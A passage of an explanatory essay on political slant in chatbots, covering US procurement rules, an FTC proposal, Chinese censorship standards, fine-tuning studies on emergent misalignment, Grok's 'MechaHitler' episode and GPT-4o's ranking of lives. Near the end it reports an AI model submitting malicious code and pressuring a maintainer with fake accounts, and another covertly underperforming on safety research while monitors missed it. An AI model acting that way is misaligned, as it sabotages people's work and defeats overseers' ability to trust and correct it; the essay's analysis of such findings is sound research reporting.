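The companies have the most direct control over the slant. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after they had first learned from text, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Outsiders cannot see such choices. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell contrasts this opacity with Wikipedia's emphasis on transparency about how people edit its entries. A company can also change its chatbot's behaviour quickly. In July 2025, Grok posted racist and antisemitic material after xAI changed its instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims.

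Smaller developers can also build a persuasive model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a small open model, which anyone can download, and made it as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. Getting people to talk to such a model is harder, and OpenAI, Google and a few others already have the audience. The research supports this part of Sacks's case best.

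### What the executive order requires

The Trump administration's answer to company control is to use the government's power as a customer. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
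- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order also lets a vendor satisfy the second principle by disclosing its ideological judgments, for instance by sharing the system prompt, the model's specifications or evaluation results. The vendor does not have to reveal the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

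The rule against encoding judgments applies only to those encoded "intentionally", and much of the leftward lean in American chatbots is probably unintended. It therefore would not obviously cover a model that favours abolishing the death penalty. The truth-seeking requirement would not obviously cover it either, because whether to abolish the death penalty is a question of values. The order is much better suited to Gemini's images of Black Vikings than to the lean that researchers have since measured.

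The order's own language is also not neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts involved, but names no conservative equivalent. Sacks has said the order is mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*.

### What vendors have to hand over

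The White House budget office set out the details in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats the two principles but drops DEI as the example of a dogma. Agencies must include compliance terms in every new contract for a language model and should, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages compliance. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it.

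At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, its training, its known risks and its test scores
- guides for users
- a channel for complaints about biased answers

An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, as with a chatbot for the public. It can request system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the vendor's own bias tests, such as the memo's example of paired political prompts. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include China's and Colorado's.

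The memo does not set a pass mark or specify a test. A vendor could submit a good score on mirrored prompts even if the same model gives one-sided answers to direct questions. Axios observed that the memo reads like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and that the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order. As written, the memo is mainly a paperwork requirement. How much it constrains companies depends on whether an agency ever treats a particular answer as a breach.

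### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

Procurement rules leave the consumer market alone. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which polices misleading business practices, proposed a policy statement that would reach it. The legal argument is short:

1. The FTC Act prohibits businesses from deceiving consumers.
2. Consumers reasonably expect a chatbot to be objective and accurate, partly because of what companies say about it.
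3. A company that distorts its chatbot's output to serve an ideological aim, without disclosing it, may defeat that expectation.
4. So the company may be breaking the law.

The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments by 31 July 2026. The agency uses a policy statement of this kind to tell companies how it reads existing law. The statement does not create a new offence, and the FTC would still have to prove deception case by case.

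The second step is the weakest, because users of Gab's openly conservative Arya can hardly expect neutrality. But OpenAI says it aims to make ChatGPT unbiased, and the FTC could hold it to that promise. A company could lower its legal risk by promising less, without making its chatbot any less slanted.

The proposal also makes a legal version of Sacks's complaint about a "DEI layer." It argues that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output, and that federal rules override such a law where the two conflict.

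### State and congressional investigations

Some officials have challenged particular answers. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might mislead consumers and demanded internal documents. Microsoft's chatbot had declined to rank the presidents. Such a ranking is an opinion, so a state that treats it as consumer fraud has to decide which opinion is correct.

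Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies in March 2025 asking for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had pressed them to censor AI. His inquiry directly tests Andreessen's claim that governments will push to widen speech restrictions. Senator Marsha Blackburn had a stronger grievance that autumn, when Google's Gemma model invented a rape allegation against her. She described it as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, and Google withdrew the model from its public testing site. The false allegation did real harm, but one fabrication is poor evidence of a pattern, since models invent facts about people of every party.

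### The critics' case, and the administration's reply

Free-speech and civil rights groups have two main objections to the federal policy. The first is that the government would in effect judge what is true. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, argued in 2025 that the order would push companies to adopt the government's views to win contracts. The second objection is that a change made for federal buyers could reach everyone, because companies would rather maintain one model than two.

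The other objection is that the order discourages work against discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups, rejects the idea of "woke AI" and says the real distinction is between AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. Developers already try to stop models from, for example, rating job applicants lower for having names common among Black Americans. The order lists "unconscious bias" as part of a destructive ideology, which gives developers a reason to abandon this work or do it quietly. Some AI researchers add that no model can be fully neutral, since choosing which views count as reasonable is a political judgment.

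The administration can point out that the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market and tells the budget office to give vendors latitude. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, defended the order as a light touch because it requires disclosure and does not ban any particular output. On this reading, a company can keep correcting for racial stereotypes as long as it explains how.

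That is a good reply to the claim that the order dictates answers, and the memo supports it. It is a weaker reply to the worry about pressure, because a company that could lose a federal contract over a vague standard may avoid anything that looks like DEI. The reply that the policy only concerns purchasing is also weaker now that the FTC has proposed applying similar ideas to consumer products, and that reply never applied to Missouri. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. It is unsettled whether that protects a chatbot's answers.

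Andreessen's second premise, that officials will try to widen control over speech, has held up fairly well. Some of the clearest American examples since 2025 involve officials on his own political side.

### China: slant required by law

China imposes political requirements on chatbots by law. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

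A technical standard from early 2024 set numerical requirements for this. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. It must also answer nearly all of a second set that it should not refuse, which stops companies from blocking every mention of politics. The American memo has no comparable requirements.

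The results are easy to detect. In January 2025, the security firm Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 politically sensitive prompts, and the model refused about 85% of them. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre has an obvious interest in the comparison, but its finding agrees with that of Alali and colleagues.

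Several Western governments have barred DeepSeek from official devices, mostly citing security and privacy. The American company Perplexity instead retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer the questions it had refused, which was possible because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. Perplexity released the result in February 2025 as R1 1776. Users in China do not have this option because they depend on services that the authorities have registered.

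## Whether political training makes a model dangerous, and how that compares with loss of control

Musk's first argument assumes that a political value a model learns in training on one subject will affect its behaviour far beyond that subject. His second assumes that training that forces a model to lie makes it dangerous. Experiments published in 2026 are relevant to both assumptions.

### Whether political values spread

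In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, and they sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond a narrow training task emergent misalignment. Other teams have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and by rewarding them for cheating, which supports Patel's remark to Musk that the problem is "more general than politics".

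A common explanation is that the model picks up a character along with the skill. In its training text, people who slip security holes into a stranger's code tend to be malicious in other ways too. Training seems to produce general malice more easily than malice limited to code.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether political views spread in a similar way. They took 200 questions about economics and prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each. For example, the right-leaning answer on the best tax base is to favor taxing consumption, while the left-leaning one is to favor taxing capital and wealth. All the answers are dry, academic and defensible. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set.

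The right-trained copy moved right on criminal justice, the environment and other topics absent from its training, and the left-trained copy moved left by about as much. Their answers also shifted on holiday plans and food, and the right-trained copy became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road. Answers to questions with no political association, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Graham and colleagues call this spread to other topics ideological generalisation.

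The researchers also measured how extreme the copies had become. GPT-4.1 graded the copies' answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 on 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views and 85 that probed for hard-left ones. Many of these prompts pushed for an extreme answer, so they separately asked eight plain questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each.

| Training | Extremity, hard-right prompts | Extremity, hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to plain questions |
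|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |

The balanced copy, which served as a control, did as badly as the right-trained copy on the hard-right prompts, so something other than slant must account for part of the rise in extremity scores. The two copies differed much more on the plain questions. Tone also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the same right-leaning answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style and trained on those, the 28% fell to 2%.

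The last column may understate the risk of left-wing training, because the plain questions were about ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership, where hard-right extremism is easy to express. A question about landlords might have drawn an extreme answer from the left-trained copy. When the researchers asked that copy for the best case for violent revolution, it produced an argument that redistributing power typically takes violence or a credible threat of it.

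Another experiment is close to Sacks's worry about a "DEI layer". Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 pieces of workplace advice in the style of a diversity-minded consultant moved it left on unrelated topics about 90% as far as fine-tuning on left-leaning economics did. A company that trains a model this way could get a much broader slant than it wanted.

The effect is probably weaker in commercial training, which uses far more varied data. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained copy kept about half of its shift, and the right-trained copy's shift remained significant in only two of ten areas. The effect was also smaller in Google's Gemma 3.

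So Musk is right that the effects of political training can spread, but in these experiments only opinions spread. His extinction argument assumes a model that pursues one value regardless of the harm to everything else, whereas these models only answered questions.

### Whether forced falsehood does damage

Musk's second idea has stronger support. In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues fine-tuned models on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights. They sorted the false answers into five grades by how wrong they were. In one trivia example, a mild error puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and a gross one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

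The researchers then asked the trained models unrelated questions. Models trained on the mildest mathematical errors gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, and those trained on the worst did so over 60% of the time. Models trained on correct answers gave misaligned answers at the same rate as before training. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, so the training had not simply broken them.

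The best predictor of the damage was how unlikely the original model rated the answers later used to train it. Even when the trained model wrote false answers in its own words, it still gave the true answer a higher probability in a multiple-choice test.

The researchers found the same pattern when they trained the model on single falsehoods, such as that Remain had won Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how far the model still represented the truth. Across 12 facts, the more strongly the model still represented the truth, the more misaligned it became (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions). The exception was a falsehood about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the probe predicted.

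Their comparison of two ways to teach the same falsehood is stronger evidence than a correlation, which could have some other cause. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false claim. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. Training on the second set made the model believe the falsehood more deeply, but caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 false claims. The damage seems to come largely from the conflict between what the model states and what it believes, much as Musk said of HAL.

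That won't reassure anyone who shares Sacks's fear, because a developer could reduce this kind of misalignment by making the model believe the propaganda, and the model would still misinform people.

The mechanism is the same whichever side the falsehood favours. A model trained to deny that men are on average physically stronger than women would be in the same position as one trained to say that Trump won the 2020 election, if each knew that what it was saying was false. "Anti-woke" training is equally risky if it makes a model contradict facts it knows.

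However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test partisan doctrine. A few of their facts concern political events, including the British referendum and Germany's cannabis law, but these are matters of record. They repeated the first experiment on two other models, one much smaller, and used only one fine-tuning method. The 60% figure comes from absurd answers that no company would deliberately train on.

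They did not test training a model to withhold information either. This is a big gap, because much of what critics call "woke AI" and much Chinese censorship consist of refusals and omissions. It is also unclear whether the result applies to questions of value such as the death penalty, where the model has no known fact to contradict.

### Grok's sixteen hours

The best-known attempt to correct "woke" answers went badly wrong in July 2025. Musk had complained about Grok's answers and suggested in June that he would retrain it, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). In early July, xAI gave Grok a new system prompt that, according to Fortune (2025), told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" ones it could substantiate. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about a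 user's surname and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed a separate mistake. In its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the company explained that an update late on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok received. They stayed live for 16 hours. One of the lines xAI identified told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, Grok echoed whatever hatred was already in the thread. Musk's summary was that it had been "too compliant to user prompts".

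If xAI's explanation is right, only part of the fault was political, and much of the rest was sycophancy. The company was explaining its own failure, but it did name the offending lines and publish its new prompt.

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. Changing a model's instructions is not training it, so the episode is not a case of emergent misalignment. It is good evidence that a crude correction for one slant can produce something much worse. Maginative reported that Musk wrote on 12 July that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. He had spent several hours on the system prompt and concluded that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model.

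### How GPT-4o ranked human lives

A finding from February 2025 looks more like the hidden values Musk fears. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or some number in another. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers used these choices to estimate the value, U, that a model placed on saving N lives in each country. They used the curve U = a × ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country.

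An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that are worth one life in another. Suppose that a is 1 for both countries and that b is 2.3 lower for the United States than for Japan (invented figures). Since ln(10) is about 2.3, ten American lives are then worth one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, which also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

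Later tests make the result look much less like a fixed value. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries but let GPT-4o answer "No preference", which it did for every pair. When the researchers removed that option, the inequality came back. The test is inconclusive, because a neutral option also makes it easy for a model to give the polite answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly. The forced choices may also matter in practice, because a system that had to allocate scarce medicine could not always answer "No preference".

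The exchange rates also depend on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, not including GPT-4o, similar choices as part of tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The models' broad priorities held steady, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into four to one or 25 to one.

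The most important safety question is whether a model acts on such rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high, as with saving people of a favoured nationality, and sometimes low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons.

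But the models did write worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful. So some values affect how well models work, even though the ranking of nationalities had no detectable effect.

### Why safety researchers rank bias lower

People who worry about loss of control do not usually call biased chatbots harmless. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, made a video about the Grok affair called *MechaHitler*. Its presenter, Aric, says that chatbots "saying bad words" is not his deep concern, and that he cares about the "insufficient control, insufficient caution" the failure revealed.

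Severity is the main reason for this ranking. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out humanity are "not zero"* (Royle, 2026). Lila Ibrahim, the officer in that headline, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with nuclear war. Musk has also given odds of 10–20%, but he disagrees about the likely cause.

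Another reason is that developers can fix a biased chatbot. xAI switched off Grok's replies within a day, which would be impossible after a loss of control. Aric similarly says that when powerful AI falls into the wrong hands, "it is hard to get back".

People are also more likely to notice bias. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says in the same video that "we are playing on easy mode today", because current failures are obvious. He contrasts them with AI systems "subtly sabotaging technical systems that people rely upon every day".

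The severity argument is strong if the risk of extinction is close to Hinton's figure. The other two arguments are weaker against a deliberate, subtle slant. Most users of the biased autocomplete tool thought its suggestions were balanced, and correcting a slant requires rival companies and a press free to report it. A government that controlled every chatbot could prevent both. 80,000 Hours recognizes this danger. Aric also objects to the "incredible concentration of power" Musk has as the owner of both Grok and X.

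Two reports from late 2026 strengthen the case for prioritizing work on loss of control. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

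Neither case is a full loss of control, since people found out and could still intervene. But both models took harmful or deceptive action, which is much more serious than a one-sided answer about taxes. Astra's behaviour is also close to the subtle sabotage that Adler described.

The OpenAI report also gives Musk some support. Astra's poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, although OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Musk warns about problems like a model quietly working against its developer because of its values, but the values in this case had nothing to do with party politics.

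### The reply that the fears are speculative or self-serving

Andreessen and Sacks reject the ranking because they reject the premise that AI will have goals of its own. The estimates are certainly speculative. Ibrahim told Royle that anything more precise than "not zero" is "just me guessing", and Hinton's range is a judgment that nobody can check against past cases. By contrast, governments have censored information and rewritten history many times. Someone who gives little weight to unprecedented events could reasonably rank the danger Sacks describes first.

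This reply has weakened since Sacks made it in November 2025. The 2026 reports show models acting against people's intentions in ways nobody asked for, though they do not prove that a model will ever escape human control.

Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, which is a charge about its motives. A big AI company may well gain from rules that burden small competitors, and that is a good reason to read its policy proposals sceptically, but it isn't evidence about whether the risk is real. OpenAI also admitted that its model had covertly done poor work, which is unlikely to help sell the product. Investors such as Andreessen have a financial interest too, in lighter regulation.

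### One failure behind both worries

A view between these camps is that Gemini and Grok went wrong for the same reason: their developers tried to give them certain values and failed to get the behaviour they intended. Gemini drew Black Vikings because Google wanted its pictures to be varied, and Grok called itself MechaHitler after xAI tried to make it less "woke". Aric says that nobody meant Grok to turn into a neo-Nazi and that "it just happened." Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, argues in the same video that even the most sophisticated companies have not worked out how to balance a model's personality.

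If this is right, Musk's remedy of a truth-seeking AI has the same problem. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that modern AIs are "grown, not crafted" and that nobody knows how to make one that really cares about truth. A developer can ask for truthfulness in a system prompt but could get something else, as Google and xAI did.

This view explains accidents well, but it explains less about cases where a company or government slants a chatbot on purpose and succeeds. Better methods for installing values would reduce the risk of another MechaHitler and of losing control. They would also make it easier to slant a chatbot deliberately.
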